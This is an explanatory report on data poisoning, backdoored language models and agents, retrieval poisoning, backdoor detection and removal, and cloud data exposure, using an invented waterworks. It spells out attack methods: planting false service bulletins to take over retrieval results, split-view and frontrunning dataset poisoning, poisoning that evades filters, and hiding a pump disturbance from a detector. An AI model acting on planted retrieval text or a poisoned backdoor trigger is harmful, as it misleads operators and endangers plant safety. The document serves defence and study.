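| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

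Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models. The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose, which is hard for a filter to detect.

These rates required far more than 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of tasks, in a single training run. Those documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. A more complex behaviour that has to survive later training therefore seems to need more poison, although the researchers did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents.

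In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of size, with larger models keeping less of the bias after instruction training. They poisoned models to prefer one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, but the two largest kept less than 15%.

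The two results may differ because ordinary text includes plenty of information about car makers that can correct a bias, but nothing that contradicts a secret rule about a trigger. Both studies used models much smaller than current commercial ones. The agent backdoor is the more serious finding for an infrastructure operator, because an agent on the business network can act on a poisoned rule without human approval. The operator has no practical way to check the pretraining data and depends on the supplier to do so.

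### Poisoning web-scale datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that an attacker could cheaply get false material into large public datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. The curator checks the images once, and developers download them from the same addresses later. If a domain expires in the meantime, an attacker can buy it and put different images there. This is called split-view poisoning, because the developer and the curator see different images at the same address.

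According to the NSA, an attacker can often buy enough domains to poison a dataset effectively for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that $60 is enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M. The dataset has about 400 million captioned images, so that share would be about 40,000 images.

Carlini and colleagues also described frontrunning. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before the copy is made, and the false text stays in the copy even if volunteers correct the page minutes later. The researchers estimated that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned this way. Even a small percentage of its millions of articles is far more than 250 documents.

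Getting text onto the web does not guarantee that a model will train on it, because developers now filter out most of what they collect. Graf and colleagues measured these losses for poisoned reader comments, using stored copies of web pages and the filters behind an open dataset called Dolma 3:

- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- On those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software extracted the plain text.
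- Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the remaining pages.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The real number could be higher because the researchers did not post on live sites and so did not face their spam protection. Advertisements would not work for the attacker because their text does not appear in the extracted page.

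Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training, to improve its quality. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

Web-scale poisoning matters for language and image models. A utility that inspects power lines with drones, for example, might start with an image model that someone else pretrained on web photographs. Such poisoning has little bearing on a model that predicts tank levels, because that model would learn from sensor data.

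### Vendor datasets and pretrained models

A vendor's dataset of pump readings is small enough to inspect, but simple checks can miss poisoning that changes how two measurements relate. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe such an attack on two yes-or-no features. The attacker moves records between the four possible combinations so that each feature remains as common as before.

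Suppose the waterworks buys 1,000 records from other utilities that show whether a pump was running and whether the water level was rising:

| Combination | Original records | Poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| Pump on, level rising | 450 | 250 |
| Pump on, level not rising | 50 | 250 |
| Pump off, level rising | 50 | 250 |
| Pump off, level not rising | 450 | 250 |

In both versions, the pump runs in 500 records and the level rises in 500, so checking each column separately reveals nothing wrong. But the correlation between the two drops from 0.8 to 0 in the poisoned version. A leak detector trained on that version won't learn that the level tends to rise when the pump runs.

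Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on image generators, where it changed which features appeared together without visibly reducing image quality. They consider it impractical to check every combination of features in such data. Plant data is easier to check. A dataset with 44 measurements per record, like SWaT, has only 946 pairs of measurements, although the engineer still needs a trustworthy source for what the relationships should be.

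If the waterworks buys a finished model instead, it may fine-tune the model on its own clean records to try to remove any backdoor. Results on language models suggest that this sometimes works. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) put backdoored models through two rounds of further training. One simple attack kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. A second method, which edits the model directly, succeeded only about 48% to 54% of the time but survived the training better in larger models. No comparable figures seem to exist for the small numerical models that vendors sell to utilities, so an operator cannot count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from one.

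### Malicious files on model-sharing sites

Opening a downloaded model can also compromise the computer, even if the model's predictions are accurate. Many machine-learning tools save models in Python's pickle format, which can hold instructions as well as numbers. The computer runs those instructions when it loads the file.

In February 2024 the software company JFrog described such a file on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site. When a user loaded the model, it opened a connection to an outside server, whose operator could then control the user's computer. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded the file as an experiment, but a criminal could have used the same method.

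This risk applies to infrastructure more directly than the experiments on language models do, because it does not depend on the model's size or what it learned, and engineers often save small predictive models in the same format. The damage depends mainly on where someone opens the file. Opening it on an isolated test computer may have no effect, but opening it on an engineering workstation that can reach the plant's controllers could give an intruder a way into OT.

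### Planted documents that a language model retrieves

An attacker can also mislead a language model without touching its training. Most assistants that answer questions about a company's own documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). At the waterworks, it would work like this:

1. Software divides the manuals and repair records into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning.
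2. An operator types a question, and the software converts that into a vector too.
3. The software compares the question with every passage and picks the closest matches, for example the top five.
4. The language model receives the question together with these passages and writes an answer based on them.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *d*:

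*s*(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and lower otherwise. It measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether the passage is true.

Suppose the manual gives a maximum pressure of 6 bar for pump 2. An attacker adds a false service bulletin to the repair records that begins "What is the maximum pressure of pump 2?" and gives the answer as 9 bar. When an operator asks that question, the bulletin might score 0.95 for similarity to the question and the page from the manual 0.80. The model then receives both, and a line in the bulletin saying that it replaces earlier editions may lead the model to answer 9 bar. If the attacker plants five such bulletins, they can fill all five places in the search results and keep the manual out.

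The attack takes effect as soon as the software indexes the document, and it ends when someone deletes it. The model never changes. A supplier could test it thoroughly before delivery and find no fault, because the false information is in the customer's files.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that in experiments with an attack called PoisonedRAG, planting five documents per question made the model give the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. Researchers first published the attack in 2024, so current models may be better at detecting contradictions. The attacker had to choose the questions in advance and plant another five documents for each new one. An operator who phrases a question differently might get the correct page.

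Even so, the attack fits infrastructure well. Operators ask predictable questions about known equipment, and repair records come from many people, including contractors and vendors, any of whom could add a false one by mistake or on purpose. An attacker who can write to this archive doesn't need access to the historian or any knowledge of machine learning. The small models that monitor sensors are not affected because they do not read documents, so the immediate danger is that a person acts on a wrong answer.

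## Defences against poisoned training data

The waterworks can protect its training data when it records the readings, when an engineer prepares them and when it trains the model. If the waterworks buys a finished model, it can only check what the supplier delivers.

### Signing and storing plant data

In *AI Data Security*, NSA, CISA and partners (2025) recommend that organisations hash and sign their data and log every later change. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. If someone alters even one reading, the file no longer matches its hash. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the data, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. In append-only storage nobody can overwrite a record, so anyone making a correction adds and signs a new entry, and the original stays.

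At the waterworks, the data historian could hash each day's 1,440 readings and sign the result at midnight. An intruder who later changed last winter's tank levels, or deleted the records of weekly flushes, could not produce a matching signature without the key. The guidance tells engineers to check the database's certificate before every training run, and to abort the training and audit the whole database if the check fails.

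A signature proves who sent a reading but does not show that the reading is true. If the level sensor is dirty, or an intruder has changed its calibration, the device puts a valid signature on a false value. If the historian does the signing, any value forged between the sensor and the historian also gets a valid signature. An engineer who removes the wrong 80 minutes because of a clock error will sign the faulty export in good faith. NSA, CISA and partners make the same point about content credentials, which are signed notes on a media file's origin and edits. These credentials help to judge authenticity but do not show whether the content is true.

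A 32-byte hash for each of the year's 525,600 level readings would take up about 17 megabytes, so storage would cost little. Protecting the keys and replacing old sensors and PLCs that cannot sign data are likely to cost more. The guidance acknowledges that append-only storage can also conflict with the need to delete old data.

### Certificates and inventories for outside data

Hashes also protect downloaded datasets. If the curator of an image list publishes a hash of every image, developers can prevent split-view poisoning by discarding any image that has changed since. Hashes don't stop frontrunning, because the attacker alters the page before the curator hashes it. To counter frontrunning, NSA, CISA and partners suggest taking snapshots in random order or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them.

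Pages collected straight from the web have no trusted original for comparison. The guidance suggests accepting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. Organisations that cannot check such data should not use it.

The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. A model with an undiscovered backdoor would still pass, because the certification covers only known compromises. The agencies acknowledge that they cannot yet prescribe a precise method for filtering web-scale data, and they call such filtering a best-effort task. Customers can still ask suppliers for their test results and use them to compare suppliers.

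Another recommendation is to track training data with an inventory of AI components. For each model, the inventory lists the supplier, the version, the older model it was built on, the training datasets with their hashes, and the equipment that uses the model. If a supplier announces that a weather dataset was poisoned, the waterworks can look up which of its forecasts depend on that dataset. The inventory neither prevents nor detects poisoning, and it will miss models that vendors have built into devices without disclosing them.

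### Filtering out unusual records

Provenance checks cannot detect a value that was already false when it was recorded, so engineers also have to examine the values themselves. The joint guidance recommends removing suspicious records before every training run.

Filters catch poisoned records only if they look unusual. At the waterworks, a filter might reject any rise above 5 centimetres a minute, and an attacker who knows this will keep to 5. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, 2018) presents three attacks that got past a wide range of filters, including some based on nearest neighbours and on training error. The attacks used two techniques. One placed the poisoned records close together, so that each had near neighbours and seemed normal. The other added the filter's rules to the attacker's optimisation problem as constraints, like the plausibility limits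 in the general formula for poisoning. Many older attacks that ignored the filters were stopped by them, so filtering is still worthwhile against clerical errors and careless intruders.

Careful attackers can make a filter little better than random deletion. In a test in *Witches' Brew* (2020), 2,000 of the 50,000 training images (4%) were poisoned. An outlier filter removed 500 images but caught only 248 of the poisoned ones, leaving more than 1,750 in the data. Random deletion would have caught about 200.

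The difficulty of finding poisoned data also depends on what the attacker changes. Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by the check needed to detect them. Counting the records reveals added or deleted ones. If the attacker changes how often certain values of one measurement occur, the defender has to check each measurement separately. If only the relationship between two measurements changes, the defender has to check every pair. An attack can also change a relationship among three measurements while leaving all pairs intact, which requires checking every triple. SWaT's 44 measurements form 946 pairs and 13,244 triples. For each check, the defender must already know the correct value from a trusted source.

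*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning and defences against it, points out that some filters need a clean dataset for comparison. The waterworks could create one by having staff measure the tank by hand for a week and keeping only the sensor readings that match the manual measurements.

The main drawback of filtering is the loss of rare but genuine events. An outlier filter may delete the records of every weekly flush from the archive, which would cause the same false alarms as deletion by an attacker.

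### Trimmed estimates

A robust estimation method keeps the suspicious records in the data but limits their influence. The simplest example is the trimmed average. Software sorts *n* values from lowest to highest, ignores the *m* lowest and *m* highest, and averages the rest:

*x̄* = (*x*₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + *x*₍ₙ₋ₘ₎) / (*n* − 2*m*)

Suppose the waterworks has 100 records of how fast the pump raises the tank level. The rate is 1.9 centimetres a minute in 25 records, 2.0 in 50 and 2.1 in 25. An attacker changes ten of the 2.0 records to 7, which raises the ordinary average from 2.0 to 2.5. Trimming the ten highest and ten lowest values removes all ten forged values and ten genuine ones, and the remaining 80 average 2.01.

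If the attacker entered 2.1 instead of 7, no filter could tell the forged values from real ones, but the trimmed average would still be only 2.01. Trimming therefore limits the damage without identifying the forged records. It stops working when the attacker controls more records than the engineer trims. If 20 records are changed to 7, ten of them survive the trim and the trimmed average is 2.64. The engineer has to guess in advance how many records might be poisoned, and a higher guess discards more genuine data.

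The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) detector extends the idea to many sensors. It looks for the most tightly grouped part of the data and calculates the centre and spread from that part alone. In the SWaT tests by Ozbek and colleagues, however, contamination reduced its F1 score more than that of PCA, which does no trimming. Even without contamination, it had the lowest score of the eleven detectors. Detectors designed to be robust therefore still need to be tested.

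### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

A company that buys a finished model usually has no training data to filter. From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in such models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe two main methods:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, often by comparing them with those of clean models. It is fast and works best on small models.
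- Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor. For a leak detector, the software would look for a small change that makes many different leak records pass as normal. This takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme, especially as models grew.

Detectors often failed outside the conditions they were built for. One team's entry for the December 2020 image test did well on that test but poorly on the models from August 2020 and February 2021. Moving a method from images to language took substantial extra work, and a method for plant data would probably need adaptation too. Some clean models contain accidental weaknesses that resemble backdoors. For example, an image model may recognise cows by the grass around them. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses as well, so flagging such a model is not entirely a false alarm.

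More recent studies mostly concern language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a check of a model's weights that flagged every backdoor in the study. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weights removed these false alarms. But the threshold for one of the three model families was based on a single clean model, so it is unclear how well the check would work on a purchased model whose training history the buyer does not know.

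Backdoors are harder to detect for a customer who can only send questions to a model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method on six models that feeds each answer back as the next question. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds overall, but found none in one series of 200 rounds. Another approach relies on a backdoored model sometimes producing its trigger unprompted. In a test reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.

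Defenders can also monitor a language model while it runs. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares the model's output with the predictions of a smaller second model and raises an alarm when the two disagree unusually often. In the main experiments, where the backdoors worked almost every time, the method missed at most 0.3% of triggered inputs. It may fail if the second model has learned the same backdoor, because the two models then agree on the malicious answer. This could happen if a supplier trained both on the same poisoned data.

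Detection also depends on the kind of trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the detectors could recognise a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, but those that inspect the model's internal activity did worse when the trigger depended on context.

### Removing a backdoor

Methods for removing backdoors usually retrain the model. SEAM, a method from the TrojAI programme, first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The defender does not need to know the backdoor's trigger.

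A removal method can also damage the model, so TrojAI scored both effects together:

fidelity = (*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀ × *A*₁/*A*₀

*S*₀ and *S*₁ are the attack's success rates before and after treatment, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the model's accuracies on clean inputs. If treatment cuts the success rate from 95% to 5% but lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.85.

*BackFlush* (2026) reports that its method cut the success rate of several kinds of backdoor trigger in language models from 95–99% to below 1%. These were the study's own test attacks, though, and an attacker who knew the method might design a backdoor to survive it. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains.

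It is usually simpler to retrain a small plant model from scratch than to repair it. Some detectors, such as those based on PCA, train in seconds. The waterworks needs a clean data archive for this, so old signed copies are valuable. It cannot retrain a purchased language model this way because it lacks the training data and computing power.

### Voting by models trained on separate data

A company that trains its own model can limit how much any one record affects the result. The joint guidance recommends combining the outputs of several models by vote, because poisoned records may then affect only some of them. This works only if the models are trained on different records, since models trained on the same poisoned archive may all make the same mistake.

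Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved how much protection such a vote can give:

1. Software assigns each training record to one of *k* separate parts, using a hash of the record.
2. It trains one model on each part.
3. Every model votes on a new reading, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

An added or deleted record changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each vote that switches narrows the winner's lead by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes, the runner-up has *n*₂ and ties go to the winner, the result is safe against

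*r* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2

added or deleted records, rounded down. This is called a certified defence, because the limit holds whatever the false records contain. Nobody has to recognise them.

Suppose 50 models assess a suspicious tank level, and 40 vote for an alarm and 10 against. The formula gives a limit of (40 − 10)/2 = 15 corrupted records. In the worst case, 15 such records flip 15 votes and produce a tie of 25 to 25. The alarm stands if ties count as alarms; otherwise, the limit drops to 14.

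The limit of 15 covers added and deleted records. Altering a record amounts to deleting the old version and adding a new one, possibly in a different part, so the vote is safe against only seven altered records. The waterworks can raise this to 15 by assigning records to parts by something the attacker cannot change, such as their position in a signed log.

The parts of the training data must also stay separate at every step. If all 50 models scale their inputs by the highest level in the whole archive, one false record can affect every vote. Levine and Feizi corrected an error of this kind in the method they started from. A shared alarm threshold set on poisoned data would cause the same problem.

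### How small the guarantee is

The SWaT training pool held about 276,700 records, so a contamination budget of 1% means roughly 2,767 false ones. That is 184 times as many as the vote of 40 to 10 can withstand. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models is safe against only 25. To guarantee a result against 2,767 added records, the plant would need at least 5,534 models, each trained on about 50 records. The 60 forged readings that the clock error left in the waterworks' archive would also exceed the limit of 25 for 50 models.

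The guarantee also applies to each decision separately. A different reading might split the models 27 to 23, and the vote could then tolerate at most two corrupted records.

More models do not always help, because each one has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi found this on three sets of images:

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Added or deleted images despite which at least half of all test images are sure to be classified correctly |
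|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| | | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| | | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| | | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

On the two harder datasets, adding models reduced both accuracy and protection. Plant data is repetitive, so it may behave more like the digits, but Levine and Feizi tested only images. The method can also fail when data is sparse. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) examines models that learn from networks of connected points. When both labels and connections might be false, the data could typically be split into only about ten parts, which gave hardly any useful guarantee against even one false label or connection.

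The guarantees are much stronger if only the labels can be wrong, because every model can then learn from all the readings while using only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.02%, and half of the test images were safe against 392 wrong labels. A plant with signed readings but an unreliable logbook might be close to this case, provided the readings are true. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees from fewer models by also calculating how many wrong labels each model can tolerate, although its exact method requires very wide neural networks.

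Plant records are timestamped, so the training data can also be divided by time. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) describes training one model per period. If the waterworks trained 50 weekly models and they voted 40 to 10 for an alarm, an intruder who corrupted every record for 15 consecutive weeks could not overturn it. This holds only if the intruder cannot rewrite earlier weeks' records, so it depends on append-only storage. Weekly models would probably also be less accurate, because a model trained on one week of July data has no examples of winter demand.

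Voting may protect against real attacks better than the guarantee suggests. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that manipulated 10% of the data used to adjust a language model. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against 20 models that voted on each word or part of a word. A different attack might succeed more often, since no proof covers poisoning on this scale.

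Training several models to vote need not take longer than training one, because each can be smaller. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) reports training times of 5.3 hours for a single image model and 2.9 hours for 16 narrower ones. Running the 16 models took up to eight times as long as running the single model, 119.4 seconds instead of 14.8 for 50,000 images. That is about 2.4 milliseconds per image, which would not matter to a waterworks that takes one reading a minute.

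### Choosing a model that tolerates contamination

The SWaT results show why engineers, who often choose the detector with the best score on clean data, should also test how each candidate behaves after training on poisoned data. The waterworks can take a trusted set of records, add simulated leaks marked as normal, retrain each candidate and test it on clean data. Repeating all the tests by Ozbek and colleagues would require 36 training runs per detector, which at their training speeds would take under a minute for PCA and about 2.6 hours for KNN.

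The choice then depends on how likely contamination is. On clean data, LOF's F1 score is 0.063 above PCA's, but with 1% random contamination it falls at least 0.370 or so below. If *p* is the probability of such contamination, LOF has the higher expected score only when

0.063(1 − *p*) > 0.370*p*,

which means that *p* must be below about 15%. A plant with signed, well-kept records may reasonably choose LOF. One that trains on merged exports of uncertain origin has a good reason to choose PCA, even though PCA misses more attacks if the data turns out to be clean.

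## How plant data is exposed in a third-party cloud

A waterworks with clean training data and a well-tested model can still have its data exposed if another company stores the readings or runs the model. For example, the waterworks might send its readings every night to a cloud provider, which trains and runs the leak detector. Staff might also ask a language model on the provider's computers about the pump manuals.

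### From the historian to the provider

The data passes through several places on the way, and different people have access to it at each one:

| Step | At the waterworks | Who can read the data | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Software copies the day's readings from the historian into a file | Plant engineers and anyone who can use the export computer | The same people |
| Transfer | The file crosses the internet in encrypted form | Outsiders on the route see only its size and timing | Nobody unnoticed, if the encryption works properly |
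| Storage | The provider keeps the file on its disks | Staff with an account, some of the provider's administrators, anyone with a valid key or link | Anyone whose account, key or link allows writing |
| Training | The provider's computers decrypt the readings and fit the model | The provider's software and the engineers who maintain it | The same engineers, who can also change the model |
| Prompts and logs | The provider records questions, attached documents and answers | Support and security staff, possibly teams that train later models | Administrators of the logs |
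| Backups | The provider copies everything to other data centres | Backup administrators | The same administrators |
| Subcontractors | Outside firms run data centres or customer support for the provider | Anyone to whom the provider has given access | The same people, if their access allows writing |

Encryption offers limited protection because the provider's computers normally have to decrypt the readings before they can train on them. Copies of a deleted file may also remain in backups for some time. The waterworks usually has no contract with the subcontractors and may not know who they are. CISA therefore advises operators to find out where their data is stored and how vendors use it, especially if the vendors work remotely or from abroad.

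The last column of the table matters for poisoning because someone who can overwrite the stored file can corrupt the next training run without entering the plant.

### Engineering data and process readings

CISA distinguishes two kinds of sensitive plant data. The first, engineering data, includes network diagrams, equipment lists, control logic and safety documents. At the waterworks, a logic diagram shows that the pump starts at 2 metres and stops at 4, and a network diagram shows which computers can reach the PLC. Both may stay accurate for ten years. If they are stolen, the company cannot quickly change them as it would a password, because making them obsolete would require an expensive redesign of the plant.

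An attacker can learn more from a long record of process readings, such as pressures, flows and voltages, than from a single reading, which quickly goes out of date. A year of level readings from a town's water tank, for example, shows when the town uses the most water, when staff flush the tank and how low the level gets on hot evenings, when a stopped pump would do the most harm. A model trained on the readings may also retain traces of them long after the operator has deleted the originals.

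According to ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach*, a hacker offered 139 gigabytes of engineering data on three US electricity companies for 6.5 bitcoin, a little under $600,000. The hacker claimed to have taken the 892 files from Pickett and Associates, a Florida firm that designs power lines. More than 800 of them were said to be laser scans of transmission routes and substations. Pickett did not respond to ITPro's questions, so neither the theft nor its method is confirmed. The offer also does not show that anyone bought the data. If the files are genuine, the utilities can do little about the exposure, because they cannot readily move their pylons and substations.

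### Fitting a model of the plant from stolen readings

An outsider who has both the commands sent to a machine and the resulting measurements can work out how the machine responds. Engineers call this system identification and use it to design controllers.

At the waterworks, the level falls by 1 centimetre a minute while the pump is off, because the town is drawing water, and rises by 2 while the pump is on. The pump must therefore add 3 centimetres a minute. With *h* for the level in centimetres and *u* = 1 when the pump runs and 0 when it does not, the plant follows

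*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ − 1 + 3*u*ₜ

Real readings contain noise and demand varies, so an outsider would fit the two numbers to thousands of records by minimising prediction error, as the plant's own engineer would.

In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) carried this out on a simulated electric motor. Their attacker only records the controller's commands and the motor's speed. A small neural network then learns to predict the current speed from the current command and the preceding speeds.

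The simulated motor switched at random between standstill and 1 radian per second. The attacker recorded ten one-minute runs at 50 samples a second and used the two seconds after each switch, because data from a motor that is changing speed are more informative than data from one running steadily. The researchers trained 30 such networks. Their mean squared error averaged 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.004 radians per second, or 0.4% of the motor's range.

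An attacker who can also alter signals inside the plant can use such a model to hide a disturbance. In the invented waterworks, an intruder keeps the pump running for an hour after the PLC has switched it off, which leaves the level 180 centimetres too high. To hide this, the intruder subtracts the pump's effect, 3 centimetres per minute, from the readings. If the intruder's model puts the effect at 2.9 centimetres instead, the reported level will be 6 centimetres too high after an hour, and a detector that forecasts an hour ahead with a threshold of 5 centimetres would raise an alarm. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier research that proves such an attack stays hidden only to the extent that the attacker's model is accurate.

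Stolen readings save an attacker time and lower the risk of being noticed, though they don't by themselves give control of a pump. Fernandes and colleagues note that listening can take a long time if a plant mostly runs steadily, and that an attacker who sends test commands to speed this up is easier to notice. A year-long archive in the cloud already contains every start, stop and flush from that year.

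The experiment is weaker evidence about complicated plants. The motor was a simulation with simple linear behaviour, the attacker knew in advance how many past speeds the model needed, and the researchers did not test whether an attack based on the model would escape detection. An archive with one value a minute also leaves out anything faster. It would be good enough for modelling a water tank but probably not a generator's voltage control.

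### Misconfigured storage

An organization can expose its cloud data simply by publishing a link to it. In 2023 the cloud-security company Wiz found such a link in a public collection of image-recognition models that Microsoft's AI researchers had put on the software site GitHub. The link was meant to let people download the models, but according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, it opened the researchers' entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. Those files included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

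Microsoft's researchers published the link in July 2020 and later extended its expiry date to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it, so it had been public for almost three years. An administrator would have had trouble noticing the exposure, because the storage account still appeared private and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps no record when someone creates this type of link.

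Microsoft (2023) stated that no customer data was exposed. Its scanner had found the link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. Employees of one of the largest cloud providers made these mistakes, and an engineer at a small utility who shares a year of pump data with a consultant could easily make them too.

### Stolen keys and passwords

Attackers can also log in as if they were customers. In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations in Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, describes how it worked:

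1. Microsoft's computers accept a user who presents a token, a piece of data that proves a successful login. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key.
2. The attackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, which Microsoft had intended to retire in March 2021. With it they produced their own tokens.
3. The key should have worked only for private customers' email, but a second flaw made it valid for organisations too.

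The attackers could have opened almost any account in the email service anywhere in the world. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. When the Board published its report, Microsoft still did not know how they had got the key.

No customer could have prevented this, and few could have detected it. The State Department noticed because it paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of opened emails. The intruders stole email rather than plant readings, but a provider that protects plant data with similar keys has the same weak point. The Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

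In 2024, criminals logged in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. They used passwords that malicious software had collected from computers outside Snowflake, some as early as November 2020. The old passwords still worked, and the accounts did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Snowflake and the security company Mandiant notified approximately 165 organisations. According to Mandiant's analysis, quoted by TechTarget, login details for at least 79.7% of the accounts used in the attacks had been exposed previously. Snowflake took part in this analysis and has an interest in showing that its own systems were not at fault, but the details fit the explanation that the weak point was on the customers' side. A waterworks that keeps data in a third-party cloud could be exposed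 in the same way through one forgotten account of a former contractor.

### Stolen tokens of connected applications

Many cloud services let customers connect other companies' applications, which then receive their own tokens and can fetch data at any time without a password. Requiring a second proof of identity at login does not stop a thief who steals one of these tokens, because the thief never has to log in.

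Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft (the name has nothing to do with model drift), had such tokens for its customers' databases at Salesforce, a provider of sales and support software. Attackers stole the tokens and exported large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August 2025, according to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

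The attackers were mainly looking for more login details, so they searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and Snowflake tokens. Customer-support records often contain these because people paste them in when they ask for help. An engineer at a waterworks, for example, might have sent a vendor the password for remote access to the plant. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google found that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

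### Breaches at energy companies in 2026

Energy companies have lost data through outside services and exposed systems this year, though the confirmed losses are customer records. The French energy company Engie said data had leaked from a marketing platform its partners used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Energy Giant Engie Notifies Customers of Supply Chain Breach*. The data could include names, addresses, contract numbers and the identification numbers of energy connections, but no bank details. Engie said its own IT systems were not compromised. A year earlier, an extortion group claimed to hold 3 gigabytes of data from Engie's US retail business after breaking into more than 100 companies' Salesforce databases.

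CenterPoint Energy, a US electricity and gas utility, confirmed in September that an intruder had obtained customers' personal data through one of its external-facing systems. Its operations continued normally. TechRadar's *CenterPoint Energy confirms hackers compromised networks and stole data* (2026) reports that the thief claims to have taken 7.49 million files through a poorly secured API, but the company has not confirmed the number. TechRadar does not name a cloud provider.

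Criminals can use such records for fraud, but the records are of little use for planning damage to a plant. The Pickett files, if real, would be more useful for that. No confirmed theft of process readings from a cloud AI service seems to be public, so the evidence of danger to plant data comes from what has happened to other data in the same kinds of systems.

### Prompts, logs and foreign legal orders

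People who question a language model can expose more data than they realise. When an operator at the waterworks asks about pump 2, the software attaches perhaps five passages from the manuals and repair records to the question. If the provider keeps its logs, 1,000 such questions could leave up to 5,000 passages on its computers, enough to piece together much of the manual. The provider may also train later models on the questions if the contract allows it. CISA warns that operational data may contain trade secrets and advises operators not to share sensitive data with models that outside companies host.

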